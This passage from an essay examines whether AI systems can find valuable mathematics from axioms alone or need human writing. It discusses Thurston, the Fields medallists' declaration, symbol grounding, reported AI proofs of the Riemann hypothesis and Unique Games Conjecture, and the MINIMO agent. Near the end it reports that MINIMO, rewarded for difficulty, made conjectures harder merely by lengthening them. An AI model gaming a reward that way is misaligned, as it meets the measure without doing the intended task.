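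A closed system could find the statement about limits and prove everything that follows from it. But several of the other ideas draw on seeing and moving, and these help people recognise that a problem about a falling stone or a cooling cup of tea calls for a derivative. A system without these ideas might have the right theorem but no way to identify the problems it could help solve.

As a young mathematician, Thurston quickly proved major results about foliations, which divide a space into layers, somewhat like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field, and people were advising students to avoid it, though Thurston thought many interesting and approachable questions still remained. He blamed his papers, which were hard to learn from, and his assumption that people only wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject themselves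 and get credit for their own theorems. This is one person's account of one field, but it suggests that even correct and important theorems can do little good if few people understand them.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was also defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his research on three-dimensional spaces as an example. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they replied that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the published record. Proof checkers now offer a way to settle much of that dispute, but they don't address Thurston's point about understanding, because a proof can pass a checker without anyone understanding it.

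Part of Thurston's view is true by definition. He suggested, not entirely seriously, that mathematics consists of the natural numbers, plane and solid geometry, and whatever mathematicians study, and that mathematicians are the humans who advance human understanding of it. In 2010 he wrote that "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians" (quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, 2019). A closed system can't do mathematics in this sense, however good its theorems are. But part of his argument doesn't depend on the definition. To predict which theorems will help people think, a system needs to know something about how people think, and it can't learn this from the axioms. This applies to a theorem's value to mathematicians but has little bearing on its internal usefulness, since a lemma can shorten other proofs whether or not any human understands it.

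### The Fields medallists' declaration

By 2026, AI could solve famous problems, which made Thurston's distinction matter in practice. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists, accepts that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026) that the declaration came out a week after AI had solved one of the biggest. The signatories argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, the main goal of mathematics.

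In the signatories' account, the solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify these ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook, and after decades or centuries a few would become tools that everyone uses. If a machine solves the problem directly, the solution may not lead to any of this. The signatories fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could "destroy fertile ground", and they say that AI's ideas won't fully come alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

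Schaul's example is limited because its observer wants only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As observers, the signatories would also want ideas that people could learn and reuse, which a checker's verdict doesn't measure. But the systems they criticise learned from human work and solved famous problems that people had posed, so the declaration isn't direct evidence about a closed system. It does suggest that a closed system would face an even harder task, because it wouldn't have those problems to guide it.

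Not all mathematicians agree with the medallists about the purpose of mathematics. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a way to reach it. Gowers, a Fields medallist who counts himself among the problem-solvers, didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He also runs a group in Cambridge that has tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. He writes that language models can now clearly prove such theorems without the group's insights. This is evidence against the idea that a machine has to copy human thinking to find interesting proofs, though the models learned from human writing.

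Gowers also recalls trying, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He began by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers have differences 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n! (the product 1 × 2 × … × n). He never proved Fermat's theorem this way, but he later understood the mathematics of differences much better because he had discovered it himself. A closed system could easily do these calculations, but Gowers started on them because a famous problem and the story behind it had captivated him.

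Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, more directly challenges the emphasis on understanding. In a reply in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), from the website Proofs and Prompts, he notes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and argues that mathematical truth can have value whether or not we understand it. But he wants AI to generate truths "that we find useful", so people still have to decide which truths are useful.

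### Hardy, Wigner and mathematics without an application

The most famous defence of mathematics without practical aims is *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) by the number theorist G. H. Hardy. Hardy judged mathematics by its beauty and its seriousness, by which he meant the significance of the ideas that a theorem connects. He considered Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes serious. One of his examples of a result that isn't serious was that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals, leaving aside trivial cases such as palindromes. (8712 is 4 × 2178, and 9801 is 9 × 1089.) A checker would accept a proof of this as readily as Euclid's, but Hardy thought such facts belonged in puzzle columns.

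Hardy therefore agreed with von Neumann and Thurston that most mathematical truths are worthless, but he disagreed that mathematicians need the physical world to identify the ones that aren't. The later history of number theory, his own subject, gives his view some support. He considered number theory a clear example of useless mathematics, but since the 1970s engineers have used the properties of large primes to encrypt messages. Number theorists had selected the relevant ideas long before, with no thought of encryption.

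The physicist Eugene Wigner made such cases famous in a 1960 essay on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in the natural sciences. One of his examples was the complex numbers, which include a number i whose square is −1. Nothing in ordinary experience suggests such a number, but physicists use complex numbers to state the laws of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann gave two more examples, differential geometry and group theory. He said that mathematicians developed both without applications in mind, and that physicists found them very useful a decade later in one case and a century later in the other. The quotation site Quotewise also attributes to him the remark that useful mathematics often waits 30 to 100 years for its first use.

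Supporters of the axioms-only view can argue that if people produced this mathematics by following internal standards, a machine with similar standards could do the same. This argument assumes that the mathematics was independent of the world from the start, but its history suggests that contact was often indirect or delayed rather than absent.

Complex numbers are a good test, because they seem so remote from anything physical. Mathematicians first took them seriously in the sixteenth century, while solving cubic equations. Rafael Bombelli studied x³ = 15x + 4, which has the ordinary solution x = 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. The standard formula for cubics, however, gives the solution as

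x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Bombelli found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4 because the √−1 terms cancel. He accepted square roots of negative numbers because they led to an answer that anyone could check with ordinary arithmetic. So although no measurement suggested complex numbers, they came from a problem about ordinary numbers, which people had long used for counting and measuring.

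The other examples have similar histories. Group theory grew out of the question of which equations can be solved by a formula. Differential geometry began with the study of curved surfaces, and Carl Friedrich Gauss, one of its founders, also directed a land survey of the kingdom of Hanover. Bernhard Riemann extended the subject to spaces of any dimension in an 1854 lecture, and he ended by asking what determines the geometry of physical space. Von Neumann described differential geometry as an abstract, non-applied discipline, which fits much of the later work better than its beginnings.

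Contact with the physical world was also necessary for putting mathematics to use. Riemann's geometry was one of many available theories until Albert Einstein, who was trying to describe gravity, turned to it. A closed system might have developed the same geometry, but nothing inside the system would have shown that this was the one that describes gravity.

The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember the pure mathematics that turned out to fit physics, and nobody has counted the theories from the same period that never found a use. If mathematicians develop enough theories, physicists will probably find some that fit, even if the mathematicians' taste is a poor guide to physics.

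I think these cases show that mathematicians can produce something useful without an application in view, even over a century, but not that a system could do this with no contact with the real world at all. Mathematicians' good taste may work because it favors patterns, such as symmetry, that mathematics and physics share, in which case a machine could perhaps learn it from mathematics alone. Or it may work because people acquired it in the physical world. We can't separate these explanations using history, since every mathematician so far has had a body, a language and other people to learn from.

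### A test: reinventing mathematics from set theory

A machine could separate them in principle. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that artificial general intelligence is probably further off than many people expect. One reason he gives is that AlphaZero's kind of self-play is much poorer than children's play or the competition that drives evolution. Another is that a language model's concepts are mostly "in the data" and don't adapt to new contexts as human concepts do. He wrote this before language models trained on human writing began to solve major open problems.

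A commenter on the post proposed a test in which a system would start from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and try to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The system would have no human text and no computer-generated data that relied on human mathematical ideas beyond the axioms. The commenter would let it generate its own practice problems, as DeepMind's geometry program AlphaGeometry does, provided the method gave it very little human mathematics. Benson-Tilsen would also allow general tricks for choosing what to practise.

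Both thought success would be astonishing. The commenter guessed that some people who expected general intelligence within two or three years would disagree. They might reason that AlphaZero had already learned chess without human examples and AlphaGeometry had nearly done the same in geometry.

Benson-Tilsen's reasons concern concepts more than proofs. He expects AI to do very well on the parts of mathematics he calls "algebraic", where the main concepts are already in place and the remaining work is to manipulate them. He thinks it is harder for a system to invent many concepts for its material, then treat those concepts as new material that needs further concepts, and so on. The system would have to succeed at this repeatedly to reinvent most of the definitions people use.

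The counting problem for theorems also arises for concepts, as set theory shows. The language of ZFC has one basic relation, "is a member of", and no word for "function" or even "ordered pair". The usual definition of the pair (a, b) is the set {{a}, {a, b}}, and a function is a set of such pairs in which each first element appears only once. Numbers, groups and derivatives require many more layers of definition, and at every layer the system could define countless other things instead.

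The commenter also suggested an easier target, Cantor's theorem that no function from a set to its subsets reaches every subset. Suppose that f assigns a subset of A to each element of A. Let D be the set of elements x of A that don't belong to f(x). If D were f(d) for some d, then d would belong to D exactly when it didn't, which is impossible, so f doesn't assign D to any element. For example, let A = {1, 2, 3}, f(1) = {1, 2}, f(2) = {3} and f(3) = the empty set. Then D = {2, 3}, which isn't one of the three assigned subsets.

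The commenter thought that even this would be "pretty crazy to see", but Benson-Tilsen was much less sure. The proof depends on one idea, the set D, which is defined by a short formula. A prover might find that formula by search without inventing much else. He suspected that a single theorem could turn out to need surprisingly little conceptual work, but that most of human mathematics could not. Neither gave a calculation to support these judgments.

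If someone gives the system Cantor's theorem as a goal, even stated entirely in terms of membership, the system has the second degree of contact, because a person has chosen the problem. It would be a much stronger result if the system found the theorem itself and singled it out as important.

We would also learn more from the broader test if the system passed than if it failed. Reinventing most of our definitions from ZFC would be strong evidence that mathematical taste doesn't depend on human experience. A system that failed might be a poor learner, or it might have developed good concepts that people never needed. To find out which, someone would have to judge unfamiliar mathematics by something other than its resemblance to ours.

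## The view that human writing supplies the contact a model needs

The AI systems that prove new theorems today are trained on textbooks, research papers, forum posts and much else, rather than starting from the axioms of set theory. A third view is that this writing gives them all the contact with the real world they need. People who counted goods, surveyed land and argued with colleagues decided which mathematics was worth writing down. A model that learns from their writing inherits those decisions, so on this view it needs no senses of its own.

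### How people's choices get into text

People who hold this view accept much of what von Neumann and Thurston believed about where good mathematics comes from. They deny only that every learner has to repeat the process. For example, Gauss surveyed Hanover before his work on differential geometry, but a student can learn the subject without doing a survey first.

Mathematical text reflects choices that mathematicians have already made. The words "Let G be a" very often precede "group" or "graph", and almost never a description of one of the countless structures that nobody has named. A model that predicts such text well has to learn which concepts people use, which theorems they cite, which open problems they describe as important, and which tools they apply to which kinds of problem.

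Predicting the temperature of the cooling cup of tea calls for a derivative. Physics textbooks give the rule that a warm object cools at a rate proportional to the gap between its temperature and the room's. If the tea starts at 90°C in a room at 20°C and cools to 60°C after ten minutes, the gap has shrunk from 70 degrees to 40. Over the next ten minutes it shrinks by the same ratio, to about 23 degrees, so the tea reaches about 43°C. A model can learn to do this calculation from text without having felt heat, but someone had to measure the 60°C with a thermometer.

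### The symbol grounding problem

Critics object that symbols can't get their meaning from other symbols alone. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. A person who already spoke another language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do, but for someone with no first language, every definition would lead only to more unknown symbols.

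Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols to things a system can perceive, and to define the others by describing them with those basic symbols. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes", without having seen one.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult, it can send a suitable compliment. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to use sticks for defence. The octopus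 can't help, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on expressions can't learn meaning, because it has no evidence about what speakers want to communicate.

In an appendix, they also tested GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, by having it continue the phrase "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the task was beyond any model that learns from text alone. But the same year, Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, another text-only model, got every two-digit addition in their test right when its prompt included worked examples.

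Bender and Koller could reply that GPT-3 had learned only how strings of digits continue, not that digits count anything. This reply preserves their objection as a claim about meaning, but the objection then no longer predicts which tasks a text-only model will fail at. Those predictions are what matter for whether a model can produce useful mathematics.

The octopus also has only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model is trained on what millions of people wrote about bears, sticks and self-defence, including descriptions of how sticks break and what bears do when they charge. The thought experiment is most convincing for situations that nobody has written about.

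### Thought and reference without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had any senses. It might have no concept of red, but it could think about itself, logic and mathematics. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself rule out thought, though it doesn't follow that any current model thinks.

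Another reply is that words can refer to things through a community's use of them. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still meant elms because other speakers in his community could tell the trees apart. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this idea to language models. A model learns from text whose history leads back to people who dealt with the things they wrote about, and that history may be enough for the model's words to refer to the same things.

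Some philosophers think a speaker must also intend to use a word as the community does, and they can reasonably doubt that a language model has such intentions. Even if it does, a speaker can refer to something while knowing little about it. Putnam could talk about elms and still point at the wrong tree. Similarly, a model's word "manifold" could refer to manifolds even if the model can't tell which theorems about them are worth proving. The middle view is right only if the model has learned some of the community's judgment along with its vocabulary.

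### Do mathematical objects need grounding?

Nobody has ever seen the number two, so it isn't clear that the senses give people an advantage in learning mathematics. Paul Benacerraf argued in *Mathematical Truth* (1973) that if knowing about something requires a causal connection to it, then it is hard to explain how anyone knows about numbers, because numbers don't cause anything.

In an earlier paper, *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), Benacerraf pointed out that set theory offers several definitions of the number two, including {{∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, and {∅, {∅}}. Arithmetic works equally well with either, and nothing about the number two favours one over the other. He concluded that only a number's relations to the other numbers in the sequence matter. Text shows relations between symbols very well, so mathematics is a much more promising subject for a text-only learner than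 elms or bears.

Harnad could answer that people ground the small numbers by counting things, then reach everything else by description, as with the zebra. A result in logic called the compactness theorem also gives us reason to think that axioms alone leave something out. We can add a new symbol c to the standard first-order axioms of arithmetic, along with the statements c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on forever. Any finite selection of these statements is true of the ordinary numbers if c stands for a large enough one. The theorem therefore guarantees that some structure satisfies all the axioms and statements at once, and in that structure c is bigger than every ordinary number.

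Everything we can prove from the original axioms also holds in this strange structure. So a learner with only those axioms can't use proofs to show that it is studying the numbers we count with. People can say that they mean the numbers you reach by starting at zero and repeatedly adding one, but a language model can read that sentence too. Philosophers disagree about whether actually counting does more to settle which numbers we mean, since nobody counts very far.

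None of this affects whether a proof is valid. Grounding matters more when matching a formal statement to what people intend, as with the misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zero. Even there, text is often enough, because a model can learn from thousands of books that the theorem concerns positive numbers. The grounding objection is strongest for facts that nobody has written down, such as the temperature of a particular cup of tea, and weakest for pure mathematics.

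### What the 2026 proofs took from people

Language models' record on open problems is the best evidence for the middle view. To judge how much the models took from people, we need to know who chose each question, who supplied the definitions and what the model had read. We mostly don't know what the models had read. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) points out that AI companies don't publish the details of most of their best mathematical models.

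*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) describes the most carefully documented case. An AI agent attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the simplest version of the agent, a language model writes a proof in Lean, Lean reports the errors and the model tries again. The full version has ten subagents per attempt, a smaller model that rates unfinished proofs, and access to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover trained on human problems translated into Lean. The full agent settled nine of the 353 problems, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

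Erdős and his collaborators had chosen the first set of questions, and the Lean versions came from Formal Conjectures, a repository that people maintain. A model had a larger role in the second set. *OEIS Open* (2026), which turns the same conjectures into a benchmark, reports that Tsoukalas and colleagues asked Google's model Gemini to pick, from 2,649 conjectures, 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automatic proof. Gemini also translated the conjectures into Lean, and people checked the translations of all 44 that the agent proved. So a model did some of the choosing, but only among conjectures already in the encyclopedia. Those in the benchmark came from 127 proposers, and one of them, the number theorist Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37%.

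Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried weaker systems on the Erdős problems. The simple agent, run afterward, solved the same nine as the full agent, although it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof alone solved none, and neither did the simple agent with smaller Gemini models. These results fit the idea that training a language model on a wide range of text helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The researchers compared the systems on problems they already knew the full agent could solve, and the smaller models had presumably been trained on much of the same kind of text, so that training was evidently not enough by itself. The successes were also concentrated in fields where Lean's library is mature, so people had already written the definitions.

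Some apparent discoveries come more directly from the literature. In another study, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia went through 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that it solved four open problems on its own. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, warns against reading the study's headline figure of 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include problems whose solutions the agent had found in existing papers. The survey also reports that a public record of AI work on Erdős problems has more entries for literature search, formalization and collaboration with people than for AI working alone.

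The scale was very different by October 6, when OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts mentioned at the beginning. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't give that total or the number of results Lean has checked, and the published shares vary with what people count. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 manuscripts whose main result has a Lean proof, or 22% of the 722. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) groups the manuscripts into 372 problems and finds a complete Lean proof for 42% of them, or about 156. The two counts are close, but the percentages differ because many problems have more than one manuscript. Xena's figure of about 45% is close to the share of problems. OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs, so the number should rise.

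OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research problems. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems the model attempted. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't see how much guidance the other prompts contained.

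The most celebrated result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part ½. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The standard estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore off by at most roughly x^(7/8), compared with about x^(1/2) if the hypothesis is true. For x = 10¹⁶, these bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

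People had defined everything in the statement. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean version takes nine lines and uses the zeta function from Lean's library, which leaves little room for a misstatement. The 199-page paper introduces a new sieve, a method of filtering whole numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Human experts have since worked through the argument, and one told Quanta Magazine that the implications were "staggering" (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

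This theorem is also useful in two of the three senses. Four other papers in the release cite it, and mathematicians are already building on it. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for it, because it removes the randomness from some algorithms that were already fast enough.

### The Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. For example, suppose x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, counting in a circle so that 2 + 1 = 0. At most two of the rules x = y + 1, y = z + 1 and x = z + 1 can hold at once, because the first two together give x = z + 2.

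A puzzle is easy to solve if all its rules can hold at once. You guess one value, follow the rules, and try another value if you reach a contradiction. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard when even a few rules have to fail. For any small ε, there should be a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where a share 1 − ε of the rules can hold from puzzles where at most a share ε can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast general method.

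Khot supplied the question and the definitions. Years before the proof, other theorists had worked out many of the consequences, including limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems, so people already knew why the result would matter. But the model seems to have contributed more than a clever combination of known steps. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

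On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

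Riemann had posed the question, and Lean's library already contained a formal statement of it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he had been drawn to the problem since he was a student and guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge's guidance gave Claude more human contact than a single prompt provides, and he could judge which directions looked promising.

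Together, the proofs are strong evidence that a system can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics without doing experiments. They don't quite show that text alone is enough, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also accept images. They also don't show that a model that learns from people can only repeat them, because Lean gives it a standard that doesn't depend on the text. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while using AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups.

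### Zahavy's argument that models can't leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is getting very good at proofs, but he argues in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026) that it lacks another ability that discovery requires. He starts from a sketch that Albert Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, with sense experience at the bottom and a system of axioms at the top. Logic leads down from the axioms to particular statements, which people can compare with experience. Einstein thought that getting from experience up to the axioms took an intuitive leap, because no logical path leads there.

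Zahavy says that language models learn patterns from data, which is induction, and increasingly master deduction, which derives consequences from premises. He thinks they have no mechanism for abduction, which proposes a new premise to explain something. His main example is Einstein's development of general relativity. Einstein imagined that a person in free fall wouldn't feel their own weight, and took from this the premise that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy connects this kind of reasoning with the ability to imagine physical situations, which a model may not get from text.

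It is unclear how far this carries over to mathematics. Some mathematical premises came from physical experience, but others came from trying to simplify proofs. Nobody had to imagine falling to come up with the filter, which let the builders of formal libraries treat many kinds of limit at once. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof also makes it harder to argue that models only recombine what they have read. Still, the model invented a new construction rather than a new premise. Khot had already laid down the requirements for the construction, and the checker could confirm that it met them. No checker could have confirmed that Einstein had chosen the right premise.

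Zahavy's case rests largely on one historical example, Einstein's leap. A current model can't repeat that leap independently, because people have since written a great deal about how Einstein made it. A fairer test would withhold a concept from a model and see whether the model recovers it.

### The experiment on discovering zero

Zeng and colleagues ran such a test on a small scale with the number zero. Babylonian scribes had a placeholder for an empty position in a number, which let them tell 3601 from 61 in their base-60 notation. Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628, more than 24 centuries after its origins. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could take the same step.

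The researchers trained models on 10,000 sums with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. No training sum included zero as one of its numbers or as its answer. The symbol 0 did appear as the last digit of answers like 10 and 20, so the models, roughly like the Babylonians, had seen zero as a placeholder but not as a number. The researchers then tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

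The researchers first trained some of the models on ordinary English. To keep arithmetic out of the text, they turned most numerals into words and discarded any document that still contained symbols such as + or =, which left 45% of the documents. They compared a model trained on this filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text and two with no earlier training on text. Three of the models had 124 million weights each, the size of GPT-2, and the fourth had 800,000.

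None of them learned to handle zero, even after 50,000 training steps. Accuracy on ordinary sums rose and levelled off, while accuracy on sums with zero did not improve. Two open models with a billion weights did no better, although their earlier training had included arithmetic. The researchers had given both models new symbols for the digits and operations to keep them from reusing what they had learned about "0".

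The outcome changed when a few training examples contained zero. With 64 such examples among the 10,000 training sums, the model first trained on the cleaned English got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. A model with no earlier training on text needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. Training on the English first reduced the number of examples needed by an estimated 48.5% (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%).

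This last result supports the middle view. The English text contained almost no mathematics, but training on it still made a mathematical concept easier to learn. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a word like "nothing" might help, though they didn't look inside the model to check.

The models' failure with zero may come partly from the difficulty of going beyond the range of familiar digits, which has little to do with the idea of nothing. When the researchers withheld other digits in turn, models did best with those in the middle of the range and worst with 0 and 9. In base 8, they did worst with 0 and 7. The models also had to answer immediately, so they couldn't first reason that 3 − 2 is 1 and 3 − 4 is −1, so 3 − 3 must lie between them. And they were tiny by current standards. The experiment shows that small models don't extend arithmetic to zero on their own, but it is very weak evidence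 about whether the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture could have done so.

### What mathematicians leave unwritten

Even a very large collection of text may omit what its readers take for granted. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case where this seems to affect much larger models. They asked seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to restate theorems from one branch of mathematics in the language of a more general one.

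For example, every vector space has a basis, a set of independent elements from which all the others can be built. Modules generalise vector spaces by allowing multipliers that don't form a field, so you can't always divide by them. If you replace "vector space" with "module", the theorem becomes false. The two-element system {0, 1} with 1 + 1 = 0 is a module over the whole numbers, but it has no basis, because doubling either element gives 0 and so neither is independent. A correct restatement has to add that the multipliers form a field, which was implicit in the term "vector space".

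When rewriting statements into the more general language, the models made the statement apply to more objects than the original in 60.6% of cases, and never to fewer. They included the necessary condition in only 21.6% of these rewrites. When instructed to state every condition, they included it in 89.2%, but they then also kept it when translating in the other direction, where it was redundant.

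The researchers think the models have learned which words correspond across the two branches, but not how the theories are related. The human record may partly explain this. In a large online collection of human-written theorems, only 4.2% of the relevant statements spelled out the condition, because everyone in the field knows it. All seven models showed the pattern, but the most capable one showed it least, so the gap may close as models improve. The gap also matters less when a model works in Lean, which requires the multipliers and their properties to be explicit.

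### Choosing problems and concepts

When a model solves a famous problem, people have already judged that the problem is worth solving. By the time OpenAI's model attempted the Unique Games Conjecture, theorists had spent two decades showing why it mattered. People had likewise judged the Riemann hypothesis important and, in a smaller way, any conjecture that someone chose to enter in the OEIS. These proofs are therefore strong evidence about how well models solve problems, but much weaker evidence about how well they find problems worth solving.

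There is some evidence of machines making that choice. Gemini's selection from the OEIS is one example, but its instructions also asked for conjectures that a program had a good chance of proving, so we can't take the selection as a sign of its mathematical taste. Another conjecture that Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent settled came from Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz built in the 1980s to propose conjectures about graphs. But people had chosen the quantities that Graffiti compared, and other people had kept its conjecture in circulation for decades.

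To solve a hard problem, a model also has to make smaller choices on its own, such as which lemmas to prove and which objects to construct. OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions shows this. The problem asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, people had been stuck because they couldn't define the whole numbers inside the fractions with a suitable formula. The model's argument doesn't need such a definition and relies on two other new results from the same release. These choices look like mathematical judgment, but the target constrains them much as Schaul's list C does, because a lemma that doesn't help reach the target is useless to the search.

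Without a target, a model trained on human writing can choose what people would probably choose. This is likely to work well close to existing mathematics. It also makes the model's taste hard to test, because a question that mathematicians like could come from either judgment or imitation.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder test of choosing concepts. Its 17 million lines may contain ideas that deserve names and would make the argument short enough to follow. Nobody has precisely stated the problem of finding them, and Lean can't check the answer. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

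## What systems given only axioms have discovered

The proofs of 2026 drew on human mathematics, so they are weak evidence of what a system could discover from axioms alone. A few research groups have tested this directly with much smaller systems. Some of these systems discovered lemmas that also shorten human-written proofs, but none has gone beyond elementary mathematics.

### MINIMO's game of conjecture and proof

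Poesia and colleagues built an agent called MINIMO, short for "Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation". It uses the same kind of neural network as a language model. The researchers ran it on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, the study of reversible operations such as addition or rotation.

The network starts untrained, so its first outputs are random and would almost never be well-formed mathematical statements. MINIMO therefore uses constrained decoding, in which a program rules out every symbol that couldn't continue a well-formed statement. Suppose a simple language for arithmetic has ten symbols, and the agent has written "a =". The next symbol must start a number, so it can only be 0, the variable a, an opening bracket, or s, which means "the number after". If the untrained network gives all ten symbols a probability of 0.1, the program discards the six that don't fit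 and raises the other four to 0.25 each. This lets the agent produce well-formed conjectures from the start, though many are false, as 0 = s(0) would be.

The agent then looks for a proof of each conjecture with a tree search similar to AlphaZero's, guided by the same network.

An untrained agent fails to prove many of its goals, but it can still learn from the failed searches. Each search derives other statements along the way, with a valid proof of each. If the agent fails to prove a + b = b + a but derives 0 + 0 = 0, it can store the proof of 0 + 0 = 0 as though that had been the goal. This relabelling gives the agent examples of both provable conjectures and successful proofs, and Poesia and colleagues found that it made learning much more efficient.

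At the end of each round, the network trains on the results and learns to propose conjectures that are hard but provable. A conjecture counts as hard if the agent found a proof to which its network had given a low probability. Each experiment had 1,000 conjectures, in five rounds of 200, while AlphaZero played millions of games of chess.

Even at this scale, the agent's proofs grew longer from round to round, and it got better at proving theorems it had never trained on. The researchers tested it on 35 logic theorems from Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and on arithmetic theorems from the Natural Number Game, an online tutorial in which players prove facts such as 0 + n = n from basic axioms. So practice on its own conjectures helped the agent with problems that people had chosen, at least in subjects where people and the agent start from the same few axioms.

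### Conjectures that get harder by getting longer

Poesia and colleagues also report that although their agent learned to propose harder conjectures, these were harder mainly because they were longer. In group theory, for example, the identity element e leaves everything unchanged, so e·a = a. It follows that e·(e·a) = a, e·(e·(e·a)) = a, and so on. Each new statement takes one more step to prove, so an agent rewarded for difficulty could keep producing them forever without learning anything new about groups.

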